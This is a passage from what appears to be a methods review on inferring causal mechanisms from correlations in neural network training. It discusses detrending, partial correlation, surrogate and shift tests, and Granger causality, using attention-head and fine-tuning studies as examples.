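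*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) shows how much such a count can vary in finished models. Retrieval heads find a particular piece of information in a long text. The study counts a head as one if its strongest attention falls on the right passage in more than a tenth of the tests, on average. This gave 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the model OLMo, depending on the set of texts. Rankings of the heads by this score and by a stricter one agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The researchers acknowledge that which heads count depends partly on the measure, and they base their claims on a pattern that held under both scores.

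*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) derives its cut-off by simulating random attention. Scores can be high by chance when the context is short, because a head that can see only four tokens (words or word pieces) gives each a quarter of its attention on average, even if it has learned nothing. To be above chance at the 1% level, a score must reach 0.72 with a context of four tokens, 0.35 with eight, and 0.16 with sixteen. The researchers concluded that models with such short contexts had not formed induction heads, although some of their raw scores looked high.

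When researchers have no derivation for a threshold, they can show that its exact value makes little difference. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) selects a top percentage of heads for each of two functions. It repeats the analysis for every value from 1% to 10%, or roughly 10 to 100 of one model's 1,024 heads, and finds the same pattern of ablation effects each time. This shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact percentage within this range, though it doesn't justify any particular one.

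### Does a weak correlation count against a mechanism?

A weak correlation does not by itself rule out a causal mechanism. Rejecting the claim that a head causes accuracy to rise, because the head barely changes when accuracy does, assumes that causally connected quantities must correlate. Causal theorists call this assumption Faithfulness, and *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) sums it up as "no causation without correlation". Defenders of the assumption argue that two causally connected quantities could be uncorrelated only if several effects happened to cancel exactly, which is very unlikely. The paper describes systems in which the assumption reliably fails. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the heater strongly affects the temperature, but a good thermostat keeps the temperature nearly constant while the heater's output varies with the weather, so the two barely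 correlate.

Researchers also sometimes misread p-values. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares activity inside language models with how useful different example prompts are. Most of its correlations are below 0.1, and the highest is about 0.33. A p-value below 0.001 is evidence that a correlation exists, however small, but the paper takes such values as strong evidence that there is none. Showing that a correlation is negligible requires a narrow confidence interval around zero. The small correlations do support the paper's practical conclusion that these measures are poor guides for choosing prompts, but they don't rule out a causal effect.

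In training data, a real cause can fail to show up in a correlation for several reasons.

A measured output can't respond once it has saturated, or reached its limit. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tests GPT-2 small, an early language model, on an arithmetic task where its accuracy is 0% and a copying task where it is 99.5%. Ablating a head can't lower accuracy on the arithmetic task, whatever the head does. The average log-probability of the right answer can still move in both tasks, since it is -7.44 for arithmetic and -0.83 for copying, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 0.0006 and 0.44. The researchers therefore chose heads by their effect on log-probability instead of accuracy.

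*Wrong Before Right* (2026) found the same problem during training. It trained one model with five different recipes, and all five reached their maximum accuracy by step 30. An internal measure that the paper calls the dip still differed between them, ending at 0.66, 0.56, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.06. On a separate test of how well performance survived a change to the middle layers, the three models with the smallest dips scored 0.900 to 0.975, while the other two scored 0.887 and 0.850. The paper calls this relationship monotonic, but the model with the largest dip scored higher than the one with the second largest. Correlating the dip with accuracy after step 30 would have shown no relationship.

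**Redundancy.** When several heads do the same job, no single one needs to follow performance closely. In this invented example, accuracy depends only on the total attention that two heads give to the right word:

| Checkpoint | Head A | Head B | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 90% |
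| 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 90% |

The total has a correlation of 1 with accuracy, but head A's correlation is only 0.40 and head B's is 0.63. With five independent points, a correlation must reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so testing each head separately would reject both. Rivière and Trott suspect that something similar happened in Pythia, where some heads lost influence as others took over, and call it "passing the baton".

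Redundancy can also make ablation results misleading. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one of four heads lowered accuracy on a test from 0.843 to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 or 0.596, depending on the head. Removing all four lowered it to 0.151, a drop nearly twice the sum of the individual drops. When four other heads in the same layer were removed instead, accuracy was 0.847. Three of the original four heads would have looked unimportant, or nearly so, if tested only one at a time.

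**Opposing effects.** *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) uses an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If X is taking the pill, Z is pregnancy and Y is thrombosis, a simple version without noise is

$$Z = \alpha X, \qquad Y = \beta Z - \gamma X = (\alpha\beta - \gamma)X$$

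The pill affects thrombosis by two routes, and if γ equals αβ, the overall effect and the correlation are both zero. (In the medical case, α and γ are both negative.) Attention heads are prone to this kind of conflict because their attention shares must add up to 1. A head that gives more attention to "marinated" has to give less to other words, and if those words were also useful, the gain and the loss partly offset each other. Even if they don't cancel exactly, a small remaining effect won't be detectable in a few noisy checkpoints.

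**Noise.** Random error in either measurement pulls r towards zero. If only a fraction of each quantity's variance reflects the thing the researchers want to measure, and the errors are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{fraction}_x \times \text{fraction}_y}$$

If measurement error accounts for half of the variance in each quantity, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4. Errors of this size are realistic for some interpretability measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four designs of sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activity into simpler features. Each design was trained with three seeds and scored at ten checkpoints. Most scores varied more between seeds and between successive checkpoints than between designs, and only seven of the 34 scores could be used to tell the designs apart with confidence.

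A mistake in the measurement can also lower a correlation. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, two ways of ablating the same heads in the same model gave effects that correlated at only 0.057, because one method disabled the heads at the wrong point in the computation. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

An internal change may come long before the behaviour it makes possible, which weakens the correlation between them. If a head's attention jumps from low to high 10% of the way through a run and accuracy jumps at 90%, the two correlate at only 0.11, even without noise. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, a 2026 study, found that an internal signal of the content needed for two-step questions reached 93.25 when the model could answer only 2.5% of new questions of this kind. The researchers had decided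 beforehand that anything above 89.5 would exceed what sentence structure alone could explain. This single observation, from one point in training, shows that such a gap can occur but not how common it is.

Delays are typical of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that during grokking, accuracy on training examples and on new ones often have a near-zero or negative correlation over training, although the same weights produce both. In most tasks, measures of the network's internal representations correlated strongly between the two sets of examples. Conversely, in the language model BERT, attention to sentence structure matters early in training but no longer correlates with performance at the end.

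A cause may also determine how fast accuracy rises rather than how high it is. Suppose an internal quantity follows a bell curve while the network learns a task, and accuracy rises at a rate proportional to that quantity. Accuracy then follows an S-shaped curve. Over a period of training centred on the steepest part of the S, the quantity is high when accuracy is middling and low when accuracy is either low or high. The correlation over that period is exactly zero, even though the quantity causes the whole rise in accuracy.

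**Too few points.** With nine independent checkpoints, a test at the 5% level would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about seven times in ten. An observed correlation of 0.1 over ten independent checkpoints has a 95% interval from about -0.57 to 0.69, so it rules out very little. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) has this problem. It uses ten checkpoints from one run to test whether a score of the network's sensitivity predicts how much small disturbances grow. After adjusting for the learning rate and the size of the weight updates, the researchers found a correlation of 0.692 (p = 0.057), below the cut-off of 0.707. On its own, this result neither supports the score nor counts against it. The researchers also acknowledge that nearby checkpoints share a history. Across runs with three different seeds, the score gave no consistent advantage over a combination of simpler measures.

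### When the sign changes during training

A single r for a whole run can also average over periods when the relationship differs. Researchers who study natural systems use "mirage correlation" for an association that vanishes or changes sign despite a real influence. *Climate drivers of malaria at its southern fringe in the Americas* discusses this as a reason not to infer causes of disease from correlations with the weather.

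*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) reports a correlation that changed sign during the training of a language model with 124 million weights. Xu took ten successive changes to the weights at a time and calculated a ratio that measures how clearly the few directions they shared stood out from the noise. The correlation between this ratio and the loss on unseen text was about -0.95 late in the first part of training, about +0.83 after a switch to a different dataset, and about -0.75 once the model began to overfit, meaning that its loss on unseen text was rising again.

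These correlations come from windows of seven points. Even if the points were independent, the cut-off would be 0.75, and the average size of r over all the windows was only 0.58. The points are also far from independent, because each value of the ratio uses ten weight changes and shares nine of them with the next value. Even the first and last values in a window share four. Yule's experiments showed that short stretches of smooth series tend to give correlations near 1 or -1, whether or not the series are related. A change of sign may only mean that one curve turned while the other continued in the same direction.

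In a smaller experiment with four seeds, the strongest correlations between the ratio and the loss over the whole run, allowing for a time shift, had absolute values of 0.74, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. Xu argues that opposite relationships in different phases cancel out. When the phases were divided at the points where the ratio changed direction, the average correlation within the last phase was 0.94. But this division guarantees that the ratio moves only one way within a phase, so it will correlate strongly with any loss that keeps falling. Two other ways of drawing the boundaries gave 0.86 and 0.64. In two of the four runs, the loss correlated more strongly with the speed at which the weights were moving than with the ratio.

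Xu is right that a weak correlation over the whole run doesn't rule out a relationship within phases. To provide evidence for one, researchers would have to define the phases without looking at either curve, have enough checkpoints in each phase, and find that the correlations keep the same signs in new runs.

### Pooling checkpoints from several runs

When one run has too few checkpoints, researchers sometimes combine several runs. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) did this in a study of reinforcement learning that rewards a language model for correct answers. It tested whether the model's written reasoning came to determine its answers as the model learned to ignore irrelevant details.

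One paper compared two measures during training. The first was the number of tasks, out of six, in which replacing the reasoning changed the answers significantly but a misleading hint in the question did not. The second was how much accuracy fell when irrelevant numbers were added to maths problems. The researchers followed two versions of a model through training, subtracted each version's starting values and pooled the checkpoints. The correlation was -0.68, with p = 0.065. The paper calls this "marginally significant" and then describes the overall trend as robust evidence of a link.

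The p-value corresponds to eight points, four from each version. Two are starting points, which are zero on both measures because the researchers measured change from the start. That leaves six informative points from two runs. Even if all six were independent, the cut-off for a significant correlation would be 0.81.

The count also depends on a significance threshold. A hint counts as having no effect on a task if its effect isn't significant at the 1% level, and significance depends on how many questions the task has. Before the reinforcement learning, a relative effect of 3.8% on a task with 204 questions counted as no effect, while a smaller one of 3.05% on a task with 600 questions counted as an effect.

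Pooling data from several runs can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose one run has attention scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%, and another has scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with accuracies of 50%, 55% and 60%. Within each run r is 1, but over all six points it is -0.48, because the run with more attention has lower accuracy overall. Subtracting each run's starting values, as Fu and colleagues did, removes this problem. It doesn't help if the runs improve at different rates, and eight measurements from two runs are still not eight independent observations.

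### A null result that carries weight

A weak correlation counts against a mechanism only to the extent that the mechanism should have produced a strong one in the period and with the measures that the researchers used. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) comes closer to meeting this condition than most papers. It examines whether reinforcement learning improves a model's mathematics by sharpening its internal representation of errors. If so, that representation should become clearer as accuracy rises.

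During training, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. At 13 checkpoints, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to detect whether a calculation contained a number that was off by three. They scored the probe by the probability that it would rate a random faulty example above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score could have risen or fallen, but it stayed between 0.798 and 0.840. That range of 0.042 was smaller than the margin of error for a single measurement, about ±0.044.

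The researchers also checked that their method could detect change by using the same procedure to tell early checkpoints from late ones. This worked with activity at the model's output but not at its reasoning steps. The flat line is therefore unlikely to be due to a broken method, and the result counts against any large change in the error signal as the source of the improvement.

A small change is harder to rule out. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 percentage points, and an improvement of 0.03 in the probe's score would have been within the margin of error. The check also detected change only at the output, so it doesn't show how small a change the probe could have detected at the reasoning steps. The researchers could test this by strengthening the error signal at those steps by a known amount and seeing whether the score rises.

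## Which statistical controls remove a shared trend, and what do they miss?

Two unrelated quantities that both follow the curve 1 - exp(-5t), each with independent noise of 0.05, correlate at 0.96. Researchers can try to remove the trend before computing the correlation, or compare the correlation with what a shared trend alone would produce. Each method relies on an assumption about the trend or the noise that training curves often violate.

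### Subtracting a fitted curve

Detrending means fitting a curve in training time to each quantity and correlating the residuals, which are the differences between the data and the fitted curves. With straight lines, the residuals are

$$x'_i = x_i - (a + b\,t_i), \qquad y'_i = y_i - (c + d\,t_i)$$

where a, b, c and d are the values that make the residuals as small as possible. If the fitted curve had exactly the same shape as the trend, only noise would remain and r would be close to zero. A straight line doesn't match a curve that rises fast and then flattens. It reduces the variance of the trend, V, from 0.0605 to 0.0160, but the noise variance s is still 0.0025. The formula V/(V + s) then gives 0.0160/0.0185, or 0.86.

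The table shows how well more flexible curves remove a shared trend. It also includes a pair of unrelated quantities that both jump from 0 to 1 30% of the way through the run, with noise of 0.2.

| Trend subtracted | r for two smooth curves | r for two simultaneous jumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Straight line | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Quadratic | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Cubic | 0.07 | 0.51 |

A cubic almost solves the problem for the smooth curves but does no better than a quadratic for the jumps. Researchers rarely know the true shape of the trend in advance, and they can't keep adding terms until r is near zero, because a flexible enough curve would also remove real fluctuations.

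Detrending can create a correlation. The curves 1 - exp(-5t) and t² both rise throughout, and without noise they correlate at 0.71. After subtracting a straight line from each, the correlation is -0.93. In the middle of the run, the first curve is above its line and the second is below its own, so the residuals move in opposite directions.

### Partial correlation given the training step

A partial correlation measures how strongly x and y correlate once a third quantity, here the training step t, has accounted for what it can of each:

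$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

In the smooth example, x and y each correlate with t at 0.841, so their partial correlation given t is (0.960 - 0.707) / (1 - 0.707), which is 0.86 again. The results match because a partial correlation given t equals the correlation after linear detrending. It therefore assumes that both quantities change linearly with t.

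The result also depends on whether the control is the training step t or its logarithm. For the invented attention head with five checkpoints, the correlation of 0.98 between attention and accuracy falls to 0.87 after controlling for t and to 0.66 after controlling for log t. Neither partial correlation is significant at the 5% level, which would require at least 0.95 with five independent points and one control. After the adjustment for log t, every attention score is within 0.04 of its fitted line, so a small measurement error could change the result completely.

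### Correlating changes instead of levels

A change correlation uses the steps between checkpoints:

$$\Delta x_i = x_i - x_{i-1}, \qquad \Delta y_i = y_i - y_{i-1}$$

Correlating the changes in two quantities over each interval, instead of their values, is an ideal control for random walks, because their steps are independent and the ordinary significance test applies to them. The method assumes that an effect appears within the same interval as its cause and that the changes are large compared with the measurement noise.

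Over 100 checkpoints, the smooth trend changes little between neighbouring checkpoints, so the variance of its changes is only about 0.00015. Each measured change also includes noise from two checkpoints, which has a variance of 2s, or 0.005. The correlation is therefore 0.00015/0.00515, or about 0.03.

The trend is still in the data, but noise now hides it and would also hide a real effect that builds up slowly. Measuring changes over longer intervals makes both easier to detect. Over ten checkpoints, the variance from the trend is about 0.0097 while the noise variance is still 0.005, so r rises to 0.66. A correlation between changes over a tenth of the run can therefore come mostly from the shared trend.

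### Cointegration

Economists developed another method for series that wander but stay close to each other, like a person out walking and a dog on a long lead. Either path alone is unpredictable, but the distance between them stays limited. Granger and Engle (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, considered series that become stationary once one takes differences. Such series are cointegrated if some weighted sum of their levels is already stationary. To test two series for this, researchers fit

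$$y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + z_i$$

and check whether z keeps returning to the same level or wanders off. The test needs its own critical values, because the fit chooses β to make z look as steady as possible.

Cointegration tests can detect links that correlations between step-to-step changes miss. Suppose x is a random walk with steps of standard deviation 1, and y equals x plus independent noise of standard deviation 5. Their changes have a correlation of only 0.14, even though y follows x throughout.

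The cointegration test assumes that both series wander like random walks, which most training curves don't. In the smooth example, y - x is the difference between two noise terms, so it doesn't drift. A researcher who applied the test anyway would find a steady z and might conclude that the quantities are linked, when they only share a trend. Even for true random walks, a researcher can't tell from cointegration which series influences the other, and two series that both follow a third are also cointegrated.

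### Borrowing a curve from another run

A surrogate test measures the correlation between curves that cannot have influenced each other. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, recommends a version called session permutation for brain recordings. It compares how well neural activity matches behaviour in the same session with how well it matches behaviour in other sessions.

For neural networks, researchers would pair one run's internal quantity with another run's output. With S runs, they add up the correlations within runs, then do the same for every other way π of matching the runs:

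$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} r(x_s, y_s), \qquad C_\pi = \sum_{s=1}^{S} r(x_s, y_{\pi(s)})$$

The p-value is the share of all possible matchings, including the true one, whose total is at least as high as C. Five runs allow 120 matchings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. With three runs it is 1/6, so the test can never reach significance at the 5% level. Harris recommends at least five sessions.

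This control suits training curves well because it doesn't require knowing the shape of the trend. In the smooth example, attention from one run correlates at 0.96 with accuracy from the same run or any other run, so the test correctly shows no difference between true and swapped pairs. If chance fluctuations in x carried over to y, the true pairs would correlate at about 0.98 and the swapped pairs at about 0.94.

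A significant result still doesn't establish a cause. In Harris's example, recording quality and an animal's performance both decline from one session to the next, which would make the true pairs match better. Similarly, some training runs may learn faster than others for a reason that affects both quantities.

Researchers who also want to control for a third curve, such as loss, can't simply swap runs, because loss is related to both accuracy and attention. Harris describes an approximate test for this case. Applied to training, it would remove everything the loss curves of runs i and j can explain from run i's accuracy curve, then measure how much better the remainder matches run i's attention curve than run j's. For each run i, it would average this difference over all j, then check whether these averages are reliably above zero.

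### Shifting one curve in time

With only one run, researchers can shift one of its curves in time. Harris's linear shift test compares the middle segment of one series with the simultaneous segment of the other, then with segments of the other that start up to N steps earlier or later. In the strict version with N = 19, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the simultaneous segment matches better than all 38 shifted ones.

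Harris tested this and other methods on simulated recordings of ten neurons over 200 trials. The neurons' firing rates drifted slowly and were independent of the simulated behaviour, which either switched between two states or drifted like the firing rates. Harris ran 1,000 simulations with each kind of behaviour.

- An ordinary regression test gave a false positive every time.
- The strict shift test gave false positives in 2.7% of simulations with switching behaviour and 2.9% of those with drifting behaviour.
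- Fitting a model on some blocks of trials and testing it on others gave false positives in 54% and 92% of simulations, because a slow drift carries over from one block to the next.
- Harris also used a model to remove each series' dependence on its previous value, but slow trends remained and the ordinary test still gave too many false positives.

The shift test is only guaranteed to work if one of the series is stationary, and learning curves are not. If two unrelated quantities jump at the same step in every run, the simultaneous segments will match best and the test will give a false positive. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) notes that every permutation test assumes something about what unrelated data look like, although researchers often describe these tests as free of assumptions.

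### The same data from different causes

Even a perfect control couldn't tell whether attention raises accuracy in the smooth example. Let X and Y be the true values of attention and accuracy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let x and y be the noisy measurements. Here are two possible accounts of the training run:

$$\text{Shared trend:}\quad X = f(t), \quad Y = f(t)$$

$$\text{Causal effect:}\quad X = f(t), \quad Y = X$$

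Training could raise attention and accuracy for separate reasons, or it could raise attention, with accuracy rising only because attention does. The measurements of attention (x) and accuracy (y) are the same in both cases, each consisting of the shared trend f(t) plus independent noise.

The two accounts predict exactly the same data, so any statistic computed from these curves has the same distribution under both. Subtracting the correct trend gives a correlation near zero even if attention causes the whole rise in accuracy. Adding more checkpoints or more runs that follow the same curve doesn't help distinguish the accounts. A third account, in which accuracy drives attention, fits the data equally well.

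Intervening to hold the true attention at 0.5 would distinguish the first two accounts. Accuracy would stay at 0.5 if attention drives it, but would continue towards 1 if the two only share a trend.

The example assumes that all the noise is measurement error. If attention really fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint and accuracy followed, so that y equalled x plus noise of its own, the correlation after correct detrending would be 0.71. A shared trend alone could not explain that correlation, but a common cause could, such as unusual batches of text that briefly disrupted both attention and accuracy. So a correlation that survives a good control shows that something links the fluctuations, but there may still be a causal effect if the correlation vanishes.

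### Controlling for too much

Adding more controls can make the analysis worse. A network improves during training because each update changes its weights. The training step only counts these updates, except where the training recipe also uses it to set their size. If the updates strengthen a head and the head improves accuracy, the head's contribution rises with the step count. Controlling for the training step then removes part or all of the effect that the researchers want to find.

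Loss is a more tempting control, since researchers may want to know whether a head matters beyond the model's general improvement. But the head may help precisely by improving predictions, which lowers the loss. Suppose attention A has a variance of 1 and affects accuracy Y only through loss L:

$$L = -A + n_1, \qquad Y = -L + n_2$$

If each noise term has a variance of 0.25, attention and accuracy correlate at 0.82. Their partial correlation given loss is zero, because controlling for loss blocks the only path by which attention affects accuracy.

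Controlling for loss can also create a spurious correlation. Suppose two components, A and B, vary independently and both lower the loss, so that L = -(A + B). Among checkpoints with equal loss, a higher A always goes with a lower B, so their partial correlation is -1. If B alone raises accuracy on some task, A will appear to lower it.

A good control is a common cause of attention and accuracy that does not lie on the path from attention to accuracy. In the example of the ambiguous word "lamb", one such control could be the quality of the network's representation of "marinated". Researchers have to use what they know about the network to decide which quantities qualify.

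### Gradient dispersion in 90 fine-tuning runs

In *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, Yuchen Li and colleagues apply several of these controls in a study of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. Accuracy on the training examples often keeps rising after accuracy on validation examples, which the model doesn't train on, levels off. The researchers suggest that early updates rely on features that many examples share, while later updates rely on features that help only a few examples and are of little use for new ones. If so, different training examples should come to depend on different weights as the gap between the two accuracies grows.

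To measure this, they use gradients. An example's gradient has one number for each weight, which indicates how strongly the loss on that example responds to a small change in the weight. The researchers took the absolute values for example i and scaled them to add up to 1, which gives a set of shares q_i. Dispersion is the average squared distance of these shares from their mean over N examples:

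$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert q_i - \bar{q} \rVert^2$$

They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs per combination, and measured D on 128 training examples about every half epoch for ten epochs. The table gives the average within-run correlation between dispersion and the accuracy gap. For comparison, the last column gives approximate values for an invented pair of unrelated quantities.

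| Control | Mean r | Runs with positive r, out of 90 | r for two unrelated curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 90 | 0.84 |
| Linear detrending | 0.772 | 89 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic detrending | 0.468 | 82 | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic detrending | 0.435 | 79 | 0.51 |
| One-epoch changes | 0.587 | 85 | 0.53 |

Both unrelated curves follow 1 - exp(-10t) over 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, with enough independent noise to bring their raw correlation to 0.84. In both, 63% of the rise occurs in the first of the ten epochs. The real accuracy gap also grew mostly early, averaging 12.4 percentage points near epoch 2 and 16.7 at epoch 10.

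The simulated curves show that a shared trend can produce correlations of about this size after every one of these controls. Neither these averages nor the counts of positive runs can therefore rule out that both quantities merely depend on training time, although Li and colleagues argue that the detrended and one-epoch correlations address this possibility. The curves were chosen to resemble the data, so they don't show that the real association is only a trend.

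Swapping curves between runs would be a better test. The five runs for each model and task would be enough, but the paper doesn't report this test.

The researchers did rule out some other explanations. Dispersion could rise simply because examples with different labels become more distinct, so the researchers also calculated it among examples with the same label. Its correlation with the gap then averaged 0.784 and was again positive in all 90 runs. They had also chosen which layers to measure partly by how strongly dispersion followed the gap in short pilot runs on one task. Without that task, the correlation still averaged 0.825 and was positive in all 75 remaining runs.

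The strength of the association varied considerably. For the model Qwen3-1.7B, one-epoch changes correlated at 0.781 on answering yes-or-no questions but at only 0.114 on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

In another experiment, with artificial data, linear detrending changed the average correlation from positive to negative. Before detrending, the correlation between dispersion and the gap in loss (not accuracy) averaged 0.830 and was positive in all 15 runs. Afterward, it averaged -0.145 and was positive in only six. The loss gap grew mostly late in those runs. If dispersion grew mostly early, the difference in shape could explain the negative average, as it does for the curves 1 - exp(-5t) and t².

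### What happened when the researchers changed the gradients

Because the data were artificial, Li and colleagues could also intervene. Each example combined features shared with other examples and private features unique to that example, so the private features could not help with validation examples. When they raised the private share from 30% to 70%, the final accuracy gap grew from 18.5 to 52.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that private features can cause such a gap, but it doesn't show that gradient dispersion does.

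To test that, they made the gradients of different examples more alike during training. Each example's gradient g_i became

$$\tilde{g}_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\bigl((1-\alpha)\,|g_i| + \alpha\,\bar{a}\bigr)$$

where ā is the average of the absolute gradients in the batch. The formula applies to each weight separately. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1, all examples have gradients of the same size for each weight and differ only in sign.

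The researchers saved the starting weights and the first checkpoints that reached 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% training accuracy. From each of these five entry points, they ran four branches for another 150 updates, changing only α (0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1) between them. With four batch sizes and three private shares, this made 240 branches. The table compares the gap at full strength with the gap in the matching unaltered branch.

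| Training accuracy at the start of the intervention | Median change in the gap at α = 1, in percentage points | Conditions in which a larger α tended to give a smaller gap, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | -0.53 | 6 |
| 50% | -3.65 | 7 |
| 75% | -7.30 | 9 |
| 87.5% | -11.79 | 11 |
| 93.75% | -4.91 | 10 |

As predicted, the intervention did little at the start and reduced the gap later. But weaker doses had much less effect. At the 87.5% entry point, the median changes were -0.90 points at α = 0.25 and -1.05 at α = 0.5. The counts in the last column are also less informative than they look, because each condition's trend comes from only three doses.

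The researchers repeated the experiment with more seeds at one batch size and the 75% entry point. At full strength, the gap shrank in all five runs, by 4.46 points on average. It shrank because training accuracy fell by 5.44 points, while validation accuracy fell by only 0.99.

Li and colleagues think their account predicts this, because the late gains on training examples are the ones that don't carry over. A simpler explanation is that the altered gradients slowed learning. The gap tends to grow as a model fits its training examples, so almost anything that slows fitting, such as a lower learning rate, could shrink it. Comparing branches at equal training accuracy, instead of at the same point in training, would help distinguish the two explanations.

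It is also unclear whether the intervention reduced dispersion in the intended sense. The researchers measured dispersion in the resulting models in two ways, both using unaltered gradients. Dispersion of the scaled gradients, D, was lower than in the matching unaltered branch in 51 of 60 conditions, with a median ratio of 0.67. Dispersion of the unscaled gradients was higher in 56 of 60, with a median ratio of 23.9. The two measures probably moved in opposite directions because unscaled gradients stay large when a model fits its examples less well.

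D and the gap fell together, which is consistent with dispersion causing the gap. But the intervention also changed how well the models fitted their training examples, and that change alone could have lowered both.

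## Does it matter which quantity changed first?

The correlation between a head's attention and the network's accuracy doesn't show which causes the other. Timing sometimes does, because a cause cannot come after its effect. If a network starts to tell the senses of "lamb" apart at step 1,000 and a head begins to attend to "marinated" only at step 4,000, that attention did not start the improvement.

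The head may still account for some of the improvement after step 4,000. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, one head mattered early in training and another later.

Researchers can detect a change only some time after it begins, and measurement noise lengthens the delay. Suppose attention starts to rise at step 1,000 and accuracy at step 1,500, both by 0.1 per 1,000 steps, and researchers count a rise once it exceeds twice the measurement noise. If the noise is 0.1 for attention and 0.01 for accuracy, they will detect the rise in attention at step 3,000 and the rise in accuracy at step 1,700. Attention will then seem to have risen too late to be the cause, even though it rose first.

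Changing first is much weaker evidence about causation. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, and everything that happens in the first 1,000 steps of training precedes everything the network learns later.

### Granger causality

Economists have a formal test based on order. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, assumed that the future cannot cause the past, and proposed that x causes y if the past of x improves the prediction of y. In practice, researchers fit

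$$y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\,y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k\,x_{t-k} + e_t$$

and test whether any of the b coefficients differs from zero. The equation includes the past of y so that x gets credit only for information that y's own history lacks. If x passes the test, it "Granger-causes" y. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, warns that the name can mislead, because the test detects which signals help to predict others and not which mechanisms produce them.

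The test fails when a common cause reaches two quantities with different delays. Chattopadhyay (2014), in *Causality Networks*, illustrates this with three series built from independent random noise a, b and c:

$$z_t = a_t, \qquad x_t = a_{t-1} + b_t, \qquad y_t = a_{t-2} + c_t$$

Here z could be fluctuations in how well the network represents "marinated". These fluctuations affect a head's attention, x, one checkpoint later, and separately affect accuracy, y, two checkpoints later. If each noise term has a variance of 1, y has a variance of 2, and its own past doesn't help predict it. The latest value of x contains the fluctuation that is about to affect y, so using it to predict y cuts the error variance to 1.5. The past of y doesn't help predict x. The test therefore indicates a one-way effect of attention on accuracy, but changing attention wouldn't affect accuracy. Including z in the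 equation would solve the problem, if the researchers knew about z and could measure it.

This failure depends on the delay. In simulations by Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, a hidden input produced false results only when it reached one series later than the other. Some researchers repeat the Granger test with time reversed, expecting a real effect to change direction. According to *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015), this doesn't rule out a hidden common cause either.

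Granger's test also assumes stationary series, which is a problem for training curves. He gives the example of two straight lines, X = bt and Y = c(t + 1). The previous value of either line predicts X perfectly, so we can't tell from the test whether Y helps predict X.

With noisy curves, the test can find effects in both directions. This happens with the two unrelated quantities that both follow 1 - exp(-5t) with independent noise of 0.05, measured at 100 checkpoints. When y is predicted from its previous value, adding the previous value of x reduces the error variance by about 23%, because x is a second noisy reading of the same trend and averaging two readings reduces the noise. The test statistic is about 28, far above the 5% cut-off of about 4. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so each quantity Granger-causes the other although neither affects the other.

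Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide which quantity changed first. Granger points out that if the interval between observations is longer than the delay between cause and effect, a one-way effect can look simultaneous or mutual.

### Does a collapse in rank precede new abilities?

Most studies of training use a simpler test than Granger's. They pick one event in each curve and check which came first. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) did this on an unusually large scale, in transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each network learned eight tasks at once, such as copying, sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. That makes 144 combinations of task, level and model, but Billa estimates that the number of independent observations is closer to 48, because the levels of a task are related.

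The internal quantity was effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a network's activity varies. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the network, broke down the final layer's activity into separate directions, and calculated each direction's share s_i of the total strength:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Bigr)$$

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6.

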